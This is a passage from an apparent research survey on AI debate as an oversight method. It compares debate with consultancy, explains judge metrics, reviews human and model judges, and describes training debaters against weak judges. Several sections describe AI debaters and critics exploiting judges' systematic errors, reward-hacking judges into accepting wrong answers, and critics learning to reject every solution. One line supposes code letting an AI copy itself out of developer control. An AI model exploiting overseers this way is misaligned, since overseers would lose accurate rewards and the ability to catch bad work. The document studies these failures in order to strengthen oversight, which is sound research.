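Comparing debate with two consultants who argue for opposite answers lets an experimenter separate the benefit of hearing a second side from the benefit of letting the sides reply to each other. *Confirmation bias* notes that these paired consultants were the strongest baseline in the 2024 self-play experiment.

Elasky and colleagues used two consultants in their code experiment, each defending its own solution, to test whether debate wins merely because it uses more computing power.

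Direct answering removes the advisers altogether. It sounds like a single baseline, but researchers have given the judge three different tasks under this heading or close to it:

- Choosing between the two answers that the debaters would defend. Khan and colleagues called a judge who did this without the story "naive".
- Solving the problem from scratch. Elasky and colleagues used this to measure how hard a task was for the judge.
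- Marking a solution that a stronger model has written, with no argument attached. Elasky and colleagues called this "opening-only consultancy", and Kenton and colleagues used it as the baseline in their 2026 training experiment.

These comparisons can make the same judge look very different. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13% of the puzzles but was far better at marking solutions to them. A debate result that looks impressive next to that 13% may be a much smaller improvement on the judge's marking without debate. Marking is also the closest to how developers already use AI judges to produce rewards, so it is probably the most important comparison for training.

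Another option is to test the same judges before and after they see the arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people judged claims about COVID-19, then followed a debate or a consultancy and judged them again. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The final gap was about ten points, but nearly two of those points were there before anyone had read an argument. Comparing only the final scores would also have hidden the fact that consultancy didn't help these judges.

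### Accuracy, macro-F1 and Matthews correlation

When a judge marks solutions as correct or incorrect, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Solution is correct | True positive (*TP*) | False negative (*FN*) |
| Solution is wrong | False positive (*FP*) | True negative (*TN*) |

In these terms, judge accuracy is:

accuracy = (*TP* + *TN*) / (*TP* + *TN* + *FP* + *FN*)

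This works well when half the solutions are wrong. When most are right, a judge can score highly by accepting everything, which is the problem with open consultancy again. Elasky and colleagues' proposers were right 55% to 78% of the time, so they mainly reported macro-F1. They calculated one score for how well the judge identifies correct solutions and another for how well it identifies wrong ones, then averaged the two:

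F1 (correct) = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

F1 (wrong) = 2*TN* / (2*TN* + *FP* + *FN*)

macro-F1 = ½ [F1 (correct) + F1 (wrong)]

A judge that accepted every solution from Claude Opus 4.6 would be 60.8% accurate on the puzzles but have a macro-F1 of 0.378, because it would never identify a wrong one.

The commenter who made the "scaffolded grader" objection also pointed out that macro-F1 has a bias of its own. If 50 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge accepts half of the 100 at random, each of the four outcomes occurs 25 times, and both F1 scores and macro-F1 are 0.50. A judge who accepts 90% at random accepts 45 correct and 45 wrong solutions and rejects five of each. The F1 scores are then 90/140 = 0.64 and 10/60 = 0.17, and macro-F1 is about 0.40. Both judges are guessing and are 50% accurate, but the first scores about ten points higher because it accepts and rejects equally often.

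This matters because people and models tend to agree with an unopposed consultant. If debate only made a judge accept fewer solutions, macro-F1 could rise without the judge getting better at telling good solutions from bad. The bias is real, although the commenter's figure of 0.18 for the second judge was too low for macro-F1.

In reply, Elasky and colleagues worked out how much of their result it could explain. In the larger Qwen pairing on code, the judge accepted 79.0% of solutions after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Judges who accepted those shares at random would have macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487. The difference is about one point, whereas the observed gain was 14 points. They also recalculated their results with Youden's J, which is zero for any judge who guesses, however often that judge says "correct":

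J = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*) + *TN* / (*TN* + *FP*) − 1

Debate still beat consultancy in all five pairings where they had reported a benefit, including the two in mathematics. This seems to answer the objection well, but it doesn't change the separate finding that part of the Qwen gain came from the judge's prompt.

It also explains why ordinary accuracy for that pairing rose by only 7.6 points. Balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's success rates on correct and wrong solutions, rose by 14.3 points. Together these figures imply that the judge caught about 28 more of every 100 wrong solutions, while its success rate on correct ones barely changed. Only about a quarter of the solutions were wrong, so the large improvement on them raised ordinary accuracy much less. A developer who mainly wants to avoid rewarding bad work should give more weight to the improvement on wrong solutions than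 to the gain in ordinary accuracy.

For their training experiment, Kenton and colleagues chose the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (*TP*·*TN* − *FP*·*FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

The score is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for one who is always wrong. Kenton and colleagues preferred it to accuracy because it uses all four outcomes, is less sensitive to the share of correct solutions, and falls whether a debater tricks the judge into accepting bad solutions or rejecting good ones. They treat a decline in the score during training as the sign that a model is exploiting the judge. Accuracy could mislead them because a judge who accepts everything would become more accurate as the model got better at mathematics.

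The following imaginary judges each mark 100 solutions.

| Correct solutions | What the judge does | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Accepts half at random | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 50 | Accepts 90% at random | 50% | 0.40 | 0 |
| 50 | Accepts 90% of correct and 40% of wrong solutions | 75% | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| 80 | Accepts everything | 80% | 0.44 | 0 by convention |
| 80 | Accepts 90% of correct and 40% of wrong solutions | 84% | 0.75 | 0.50 |

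The third and fifth judges are equally discerning, and their macro-F1 and MCC are nearly the same, but their accuracy differs by nine points. When 80 solutions are correct, the discerning judge's accuracy is only four points higher than that of a judge who accepts everything.

Whether a result is statistically significant can depend on the score used. When Elasky and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B two consultants instead of one, macro-F1 fell by 5.6 points (*p* = 0.003), but accuracy fell by 2.4 points (*p* = 0.087).

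### Scoring the incentive to tell the truth

Sudhir and colleagues object that all scores of this kind measure how often the judge is right. They argue that if debate is to be used to train models, a score should measure whether a model would get more reward by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood.

A deliberately useless method called OpenTrust illustrates the problem with scoring methods by accuracy alone. In OpenTrust, a strong model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer over 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would beat nearly any method with a weak judge on accuracy. Yet it involves no oversight, and a model that decided to lie would face no penalty.

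Their alternative is the agent score difference (ASD). The experimenters run the method twice for each question, once with the model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one, and record how far the judge believes it each time:

ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the judge's probability for the true answer after the model has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the judge's probability for the false answer after the model has argued for that. They come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. The difference is zero for OpenTrust, because the judge is certain both times, and for the judge who believes every consultant with probability 0.8.

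Sudhir and colleagues also use the difference to predict what a model would choose to argue:

probability of arguing for the truth = e^(ASD/β) / (1 + e^(ASD/β))

β describes how weakly the model responds to rewards. As β approaches zero, the model always takes the side with the higher reward, as in Roger's proposal. When β is very large, the model picks a side at random, as in assigned consultancy. With β = 1, a difference of 0.29 gives a 57% chance of arguing for the truth. The two kinds of consultancy are opposite extremes of the same assumption about how models respond to rewards, and an experimenter can calculate the difference without choosing either kind.

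In a small test, they gave 100 of the school mathematics problems to several stronger models, some with a calculator, and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They replaced the logarithm with the Brier score, which stays finite when a probability is zero. Their formula then simplifies to 2[*p*(true) − *p*(false)], which ranges from −2 to 2.

| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
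| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy with questions from the judge (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

When the judge answers alone, the model earns reward for agreeing with whatever the judge already thinks, which allows this condition to be scored on the same scale as the other methods. Debate scored only slightly higher. The scores correspond to the judge giving the right answer an average probability of about 81% alone and 85% after a debate. For consultancy with randomly assigned sides, the equivalent is below 60%.

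Consultancy did much worse than a single argument, which is surprising. Sudhir and colleagues suggest that asking questions made this judge easier to manipulate. But their consultants were also prompted differently. They were told that their sole goal was to convince the judge and that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct, which may have caused some of the gap.

The simplified measure is also closer to ordinary accuracy than their criticism suggests. When sides are assigned by coin toss, accuracy depends on *a* − *b*, where *a* is how often the judge believes a consultant who is right and *b* is how often the judge believes one who is wrong. The simplified formula uses the same difference, with probabilities in place of frequencies, so the two measures should usually rank debate and assigned consultancy in the same order. The criticism applies more strongly to open consultancy,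 where accuracy depends heavily on how often current models are right.

Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that the measure relies on simulated dishonesty. It compares models told to argue for the truth with models told to argue for a falsehood, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might do so better. An average can also obscure rare disasters. If a judge nearly always rewards the truth but once accepts code that lets an AI copy itself out of its developer's control, the average difference will hardly change. Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work should also report the lowest difference a method produces on any question.

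## Who judges, and what they believed before the debate

In most debate experiments the judge is a language model, mainly because people are slow and expensive. Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people to find 68 judges for COVID-19 claims, and each session took about 11 minutes. Carro and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments from people and more than 75,000 from models. Training a debater can take thousands of verdicts, which few research groups could afford to buy from people. A weak model judging a stronger one also roughly imitates a person judging a future AI system. But results from model judges apply to people only if models respond to arguments as people do.

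Judges of debates about hidden stories also start with no opinion, but people deciding whether a medicine is safe or whether to trust an AI system usually have one. A judge who starts with a false belief may favour evidence that fits it, a tendency called confirmation bias. Even a correct general belief can mislead. In an example from Rahman and colleagues, someone who rightly believes that masks protect against COVID-19 might misjudge the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones.

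### Believers and sceptics on COVID-19

Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptical of those views. The judges assessed 121 claims that Rahman and colleagues took from a dataset experts had checked against journal articles. They questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, and stated their confidence before and after. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

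| Judges' general view | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made them worse and the sceptics better. This difference between the groups may be chance, since a test of whether the format's effect depended on belief gave *p* = 0.13. Among sceptics alone, the gap between debate and consultancy was not significant either.

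The sceptics were also nearly as accurate as the mainstream judges before the debates. A person's general view of the pandemic was evidently a poor guide to whether they would be right about a particular claim. The experiment is therefore a good test of debate on divisive subjects, but a weaker test of whether debate can correct judges whose beliefs lead them to wrong answers.

Rahman and colleagues' figures suggest that judges gave way too easily to consultants who disagreed with them, although they write that judges often resisted. Judges who started out wrong switched in 75% of sessions with a consultant who had the right answer, but judges who started out right also switched in 51% of sessions with a consultant who had the wrong answer. Debate reduced this among mainstream judges, who abandoned a correct answer in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of consultancies.

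Debate was less likely to correct judges who were more confident in a wrong initial answer. It corrected 62% of those with low confidence, 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33% of those who were at least 70% sure. Consultancy corrected 42% of this last group, though the difference between the formats could easily be due to chance.

In the published version of the study, people also judged claims about climate change, and debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The gap for COVID-19 was 10 points, so the gap for climate change was presumably close to 4.

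### Judges who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues wanted about half their judges to start with a false belief. Their 100 pairs of statements covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as exascale computing and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each development they wrote a true and a false general belief, and the statements followed from these beliefs.

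For one topic, supersonic aircraft, the false general belief was that nobody had built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. In one pair of specific statements, the true one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market. The false one was that the United States paid for exploratory research and then gave up. Someone with the false general belief would naturally prefer the false statement.

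Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds, each defending one of the two statements in at most 100 words per turn. The researchers told the debater with the false statement to argue consistently from the false general belief. Each human judge stated a general belief, chose between the specific statements, read one debate and chose again. When too many participants held the same general belief, the researchers removed some at random to balance the groups.

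| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 80 |
| Accuracy before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Accuracy after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 judges | 16 judges |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 judges | 18 judges |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028), and consultancy produced no improvement. But before the debate, judges' average accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing. Judges with the false general belief judged only 20% of the specific statements correctly, and those with the true one only 62%. After the debate, 53 of the 92 judges were right, and guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Judges who began with the false belief rose to 44%, a large improvement but still below the 50% expected from guessing.

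The judges' changes of mind are better evidence for debate than their final scores, which differ by only nine points between two small groups whose initial beliefs differed. In debate, 35% of the judges who had started out wrong switched, against 11% of those who had started out right. In consultancy, the figures were 41% and 44%. Debate changed fewer minds, mostly those of judges who had started out wrong, while consultants easily changed minds in either direction and left judges more confident.

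Carro and colleagues also asked 89 other judges about a related statement instead of the one debated. After reading about the 1970s ban, for instance, a judge might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. These judges were right 58.4% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the correction carried over to the wider topic, but the 95% interval runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

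More confident judges were more often correct. Carro and colleagues pooled judges from the single-judge and group conditions who had read a debate and then answered the question debated. Accuracy was 61% among all these judges and 74% among those who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

Anyone with a search engine could have settled most of the questions. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the questions were difficult because the facts were unfamiliar, not because they required long chains of reasoning, and that no domain expert checked their statements. The result shows that debate can correct people about facts they don't know, but it gives less evidence about debates over work they could not follow.

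### Judges who trust the AI

A judge may also have beliefs about the adviser. People who know that an AI system is usually right have a reason to accept its answer before any oversight begins. *Confirmation bias*, by Recchia and colleagues, reports two experiments on this, both with an AI that was right 75% of the time. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban.

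In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions after talking to GPT-3.5. Half of them first read a model-written argument for each answer, which amounts to a one-turn debate. Participants had been right 55% of the time on their own. With the AI's help they reached 69%, or 73% if they had also read the two arguments. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting the AI's answer every time.

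People who read the two arguments moved less towards the AI's answer than people who did not, and they were more accurate when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The result matches what Kenton and colleagues found with model judges in 2024, except that the model judges also rejected more correct answers and these participants did not.

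The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For every question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of suggested questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. Overall accuracy was about the same with the list (73%) as without it (74%). Experts reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggestions would help a non-expert find the mistake.

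After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. A search that finds no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but on these subjects a non-expert could search for 20 minutes, miss the contradiction and become more confident in a wrong answer.

The same group reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment, in which people with a chat assistant outscored both the assistant and people working alone. On the exam questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages than those who answered wrongly. They may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the assistant when they didn't. This strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, and it becomes less useful as models improve. On the reading-comprehension questions,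 longer conversations were not linked to lower accuracy.

Neither of the new experiments tested a full debate, but they set a standard that debate has yet to meet with human judges. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as consultant. They also warn that an AI's answer can influence a judge who hasn't seen it. For example, someone assessing whether a powerful model is telling the truth about its own goals can guess what it would say, and may already be inclined to believe it.

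### The same debates with model judges

Carro and colleagues gave their debates to eight language models as well. The models chose a statement, read the debate and chose again.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
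| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |

Only GPT-5.2 clearly improved. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse after a debate, though not significantly, and it also got worse after consultancy. All eight models started out far more accurate than the human judges, probably because their training data included the relevant facts. A debate therefore had fewer wrong answers to correct than it did with people, and more correct answers that it could change to wrong ones.

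The three small models at the bottom of the table favoured whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 42% when it came second. The figures for Gemma were 68% and 27%. Most of the small models' decline therefore reflects the order of the arguments rather than their quality. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant effect of order when Carro and colleagues tested it with assigned beliefs, so order probably doesn't explain its decline.

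To make the models more like the human judges, Carro and colleagues instructed some to hold the false general belief and others the true one. This lowered their accuracy before the debate to about 50%. Reading a debate then pushed Claude Sonnet 4 slightly further towards whatever it had been told to believe. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern more strongly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not follow it, since its accuracy with the false belief rose from 4% to 20%.

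These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told each judge to answer from the assigned point of view, but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may have been unpersuaded or may just have been playing the assigned role, and the researchers concede that they can't tell which. They also tried altering the activity inside the small models directly, without mentioning the belief. This alone barely instilled the false belief in Llama and Qwen, and it damaged Gemma's existing knowledge.

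Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps a judge who lacks information more than one who has to give up a belief. This would explain why the model judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment gained so much from debates about a hidden story. It would not explain why the people in this experiment improved, unless they held their false beliefs weakly, which seems likely because few people have firm opinions about exascale computing.

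### Errors that every judge shares

A judge who makes random mistakes is a manageable problem, because a developer can ask several judges, or the same one several times, and take the majority answer. Suppose three judges are each right with probability *p* and their errors are unrelated. Then:

P(majority is right) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

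Mistakes that judges share are worse in debate than in an ordinary survey, because debaters can look for them. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, argue that systematic errors by judges could let a dishonest debater win. As Carro and colleagues describe the argument, the relevant measure is how judges do on the worst claims a debater could steer them towards, not on the average claim.

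A post from the UK AI Security Institute, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, explains how this could happen. It considers debates in which the debaters break a hard question into many small ones and the judge answers only some of them. Trained debaters choose which questions reach the judge. Even if people are wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, the debaters might settle on strange ones that fall mostly within that 1%.

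The post proposes a partial remedy in which one debater argues that a claim is true and the other attacks it. The attacker may overwrite the judge's answers, but only on a small fixed fraction of questions, written ε. In theory, with unlimited debaters, a claim then wins only if some argument for it would survive any set of errors of that size. It is hard to decide which questions ε should be a fraction of. If they are the questions people normally meet, debaters may still find the ones people get wrong. If they are the questions that arise in debates, nobody knows how often people are wrong about them. A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. The reply was that larger teams of experts with more time could sometimes provide better answers for comparison, and that developers might otherwise have to raise ε until debate stopped being useful and then reduce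 it a little.

Voudouris and colleagues suggest that juries of varied judges might help, and Carro and colleagues ran the first broad test of this. They put their human judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted each group's majority answer. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65.3%, a difference of only two groups.

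Much of that gain comes from the arithmetic of majority voting. By the formula above, a majority of three judges is right about 43% of the time if each judge is right 45% of the time, and about 62% of the time if each is right 58% of the time. The individual judges in these groups improved by 13 points from the debate, which voting turns into a 19-point improvement in majorities. Voting would also have amplified a decline below 50%.

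In another condition, small groups discussed the question for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. Discussion did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose by five points.

Panels of copies of a single model did worse after discussion. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer, accuracy fell from 49% after the debate to 44% after the discussion. Copies in the minority tended to give way whether or not they were right. Seven copies did no better than three. Panels that mixed five models and gave each judge a different demographic profile did benefit from discussion. With seven judges, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. But these panels had been 61.3% accurate before reading the debate, so about half of that gain only recovered the accuracy they had lost after reading it. The experiment can't show whether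 the mix of models or the profiles made the difference.

Models from different developers can make the same mistakes. Llama, Gemma and Qwen each come from a different developer, and all favoured the first argument. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which considers AI systems doing safety research, warns that shared data and training methods may make the outputs of AI systems more alike than those of people. Weighting votes by confidence is also riskier with models. Judges with an assigned false belief were less confident when they answered correctly than when they answered wrongly, so weighting would give their wrong answers more influence.

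The only test so far of juries that mix people and models, which might avoid shared errors, had disappointing results. Each human judge discussed the debate with two models, one with the true general belief and one with the false one. The people's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change well within chance. The models became less accurate, and those with the true belief fell from 99% to 88%, losing part of what they had gained from the debate. Because each jury had only one person and two models on opposite sides, the test provides little evidence about larger juries or about models that are free to form their own opinions.

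### Can a model stand in for a person?

Human and model judges have produced similar results on some broad questions. Debate beat consultancy with both in the studies by Khan and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues. But whether people or models judge better depends on the task. People were better at judging debates about hidden stories, while most of the models in the 2026 study were better at judging facts they had probably already seen.

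A substitute for human judges should also fail where they fail, and there is little sign that current models do. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same claims and debates that their human judges had seen. It was 69.8% accurate, almost exactly as accurate as the people, and reached the same verdict as the person 67.9% of the time. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time would agree on about 58% of verdicts even if their errors were unrelated:

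0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

Their mistakes therefore overlapped only modestly. Rahman and colleagues then gave the model each judge's age, politics, views on COVID-19 and other details, and told it to answer as that person. Accuracy rose to between 77% and 79%, but agreement with the human judges fell slightly, to 66.1%. GPT-4o was both judge and debater, so this setup did not test a weaker judge overseeing a stronger model.

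Model judges are the right ones to study when a developer plans to use models to produce training rewards, as most would, because the experiments then test the system the developer will use. Precautions such as presenting every debate in both orders can remove some of these judges' known faults. But results from model judges are a poor guide to whether debate would help human overseers. A format that fails with Claude Sonnet 4 may still work with people, as seems to have happened in 2026, and a dishonest argument that no model accepts might still persuade a person.

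## Training debaters on a judge's verdicts

Training makes a judge's weaknesses more serious, because a debater that wins by exploiting one is rewarded and then does it more often. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trained debaters to argue for answers the experimenters had assigned, using stories hidden from the judge, so these experiments could not show whether debate teaches a model to find better answers itself.

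Three studies from 2026 let the model choose its own answer. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by selecting among many outputs. Wells and colleagues trained a freely downloadable model on competition mathematics, and Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model on similar problems. All three kept the correct answers out of the debaters' rewards and used them only to measure the results.

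### Training without an opponent

A judge with no answer key can reward a solution only for looking right, which doesn't guarantee that it is right. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen3 model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. Its acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

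Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy after training was only about nine points. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so hard tasks leave the most room for exploitation.

Adding judges did not solve the problem. After the debaters were trained, three judges from different developers unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer first was much more effective, cutting its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1%. But this protects only judges that can work out the answer themselves, and debate is meant for questions beyond the judge's ability.

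Debate relies on an opponent to point out what the judge has missed, but training may not produce a good one. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier theory mostly assumed debaters who already know how the judge decides. In their model, the debaters must learn this one verdict at a time and never see the right answer. The paper constructs cases in which opposed debaters never learn to answer correctly, although cooperating debaters would learn after a fixed number of mistakes.

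A judge's errors can also do more harm than one might expect. Lechner and colleagues describe problems on which the best learner makes *d* mistakes if the judge is perfect, but a number proportional to *d* × *k* if the judge errs *k* times. By contrast, when a model learns from labelled examples, its error rate can eventually fall to about the share of labels that are wrong. The problems Lechner and colleagues describe are worst cases and don't predict how an ordinary training run will go, though *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports that training collapsed into uninformative play in a small trial of a different debate format.

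### Proposer accuracy as the goal

Most earlier experiments asked whether debate made the judge more accurate. For training, it matters more whether debate makes the proposer more accurate, because users will receive the proposer's solution. At deployment, Kenton and colleagues keep only the proposer's first solution and discard the critic and any later turns.

The two kinds of accuracy can diverge. As Arcadia Alignment points out, a judge only has to be informative on average for the proposer to improve. Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and a harsh judge accepts 30% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. That judge reaches the right verdict on only 48 solutions, while a judge who accepts everything reaches it on 70. But the harsh judge gives correct solutions three times the reward of wrong ones on average, whereas accepting everything gives the proposer no reason to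 prefer correct solutions.

However, an average advantage for correct solutions may not last. If the harsh judge accepts one kind of wrong solution 60% of the time, training will push the proposer towards that kind. Such solutions may be so rare at the start that they would barely show up in a test of the untrained model.

### Imitating training by selection

Training runs are expensive and sensitive to technical settings, so Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to see where training would lead. Its method, nested best-of-N selection, works as follows:

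1. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its reasoning mode switched off, writes 50 solutions to a question and 50 critiques of each solution. The critic has to argue that the solution is wrong and may not concede.
2. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, reads a solution with one of its critiques and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The solution's score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".
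3. The critic draws *m* critiques of a solution and uses the one that gives the lowest score. The average result of doing this is the solution's value.
4. The proposer draws *n* solutions and submits the one with the highest value. Only then do the researchers check whether it is correct.

The researchers don't need to repeat the draws, because they can calculate the chance of each outcome. If a solution ranks *r*-th from the bottom among *N*, and the proposer draws *n* times with replacement, then:

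P(proposer submits it) = (*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the top solution's chance of being selected rises from 2% with a single draw to 18% with ten. With ten draws, the bottom half has a combined chance of 0.1%. Raising *n* stands in for more training of the proposer, and raising *m* for more training of the critic, so the researchers could vary the two separately.

They used 28 questions from three areas: programming problems, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Sonnet 4.6 had answered each question correctly in one to four of eight attempts, which left room for improvement.

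Selecting solutions on the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles. On the programming problems, accuracy fell as selection became stronger, even though the judge's scores rose. Adding a critic generally raised accuracy, and on the programming problems and proofs it reduced the harm from overly strong selection. A rebuttal from the proposer raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

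The researchers also checked whether debate helped only because it used more text. They gave a lone proposer a thinking budget as long as the longest full debate. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the proofs.

Strengthening the critic made no detectable difference. An invented example shows how a critic can help without having to be especially good:

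| | Score with no critique | Scores with two different critiques | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution | 0.90 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Correct solution | 0.70 | 0.65 and 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

With no critic, the proposer submits the wrong solution. The average critique is enough to put the correct solution ahead, and choosing the strongest critique only widens the lead. A follow-up analysis in the comments under the post supports this reading. It found that averaging over more critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging one added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

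Stronger critics helped on five of the ten programming problems, mostly by finding a specific input on which the program failed. One problem asked how many steps a random walk needs, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the single worked example. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small networks and found that the formula seemed to match each time, and the judge ended up 59% in favour of the proposer's solution. In a stronger one, the critic considered the network with two arms of length one, where the formula gives 6, and stated that the right answer was 4. The judge's score dropped to zero. The right answer is 5, so both the formula and the critic's correction were wrong. This judge answered in one word and had no chance to check the calculation.

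The null result is weak evidence against training the critic. Estimates became noisier as selection grew stronger, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Selection also works on one question at a time and chooses among things the model already writes, whereas training can find a trick that works on every question and make it common even if the model almost never used it before. Arcadia Alignment therefore regards success under selection as necessary but not sufficient for a debate format to work in training.

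### Better solutions, worse verdicts

Wells and colleagues trained both sides by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts and the higher-scoring ones become more likely. Two copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B played proposer and critic on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. The judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Debates lasted two turns (a solution and a critique) or four (adding a rebuttal and a final reply from the critic). For comparison, they also trained a lone proposer on the judge's verdicts and another on the true answers.

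Proposer accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate led to final accuracy between that of the lone proposer and that of training on true answers, as the researchers had hoped. When they repeated the experiment with the debaters' own base model as judge, the different kinds of training led to similar accuracy. This judge could already classify nearly all the solutions correctly at the start.

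In four-turn debates, the Llama judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong terms, whether or not it had found a mistake. The same happened with the stronger judge, but more slowly and less severely.

The proposer could keep improving because this kind of training compares attempts at the same problem with one another. Even if the judge rejects nearly everything, correct solutions still score above the average attempt as long as the judge rejects them slightly less often than incorrect ones. The proposer learns from that difference, as with the harsh judge above.

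Wells and colleagues blame the game's rules more than the particular models. Their critic earned a reward only when the judge rejected the solution, so it gained nothing by being honest. It also always had the last word. They suggest penalising critiques that the proposer can show are baseless, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time.

The gain in proposer accuracy is preliminary. The published curves come from one random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the lone proposer's prompts. They also did not test an untrained critic, so the gain may have come from having any critic, trained or not. Carro and colleagues conclude from the 2026 work that debate is a promising way to train models, but that preventing judge exploitation "remains an open challenge".

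### The Gemini experiment

Kenton and colleagues had more computing power and got a more encouraging result. Their debaters shared one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was kept fixed. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The debaters' model started slightly below that score and soon passed it.

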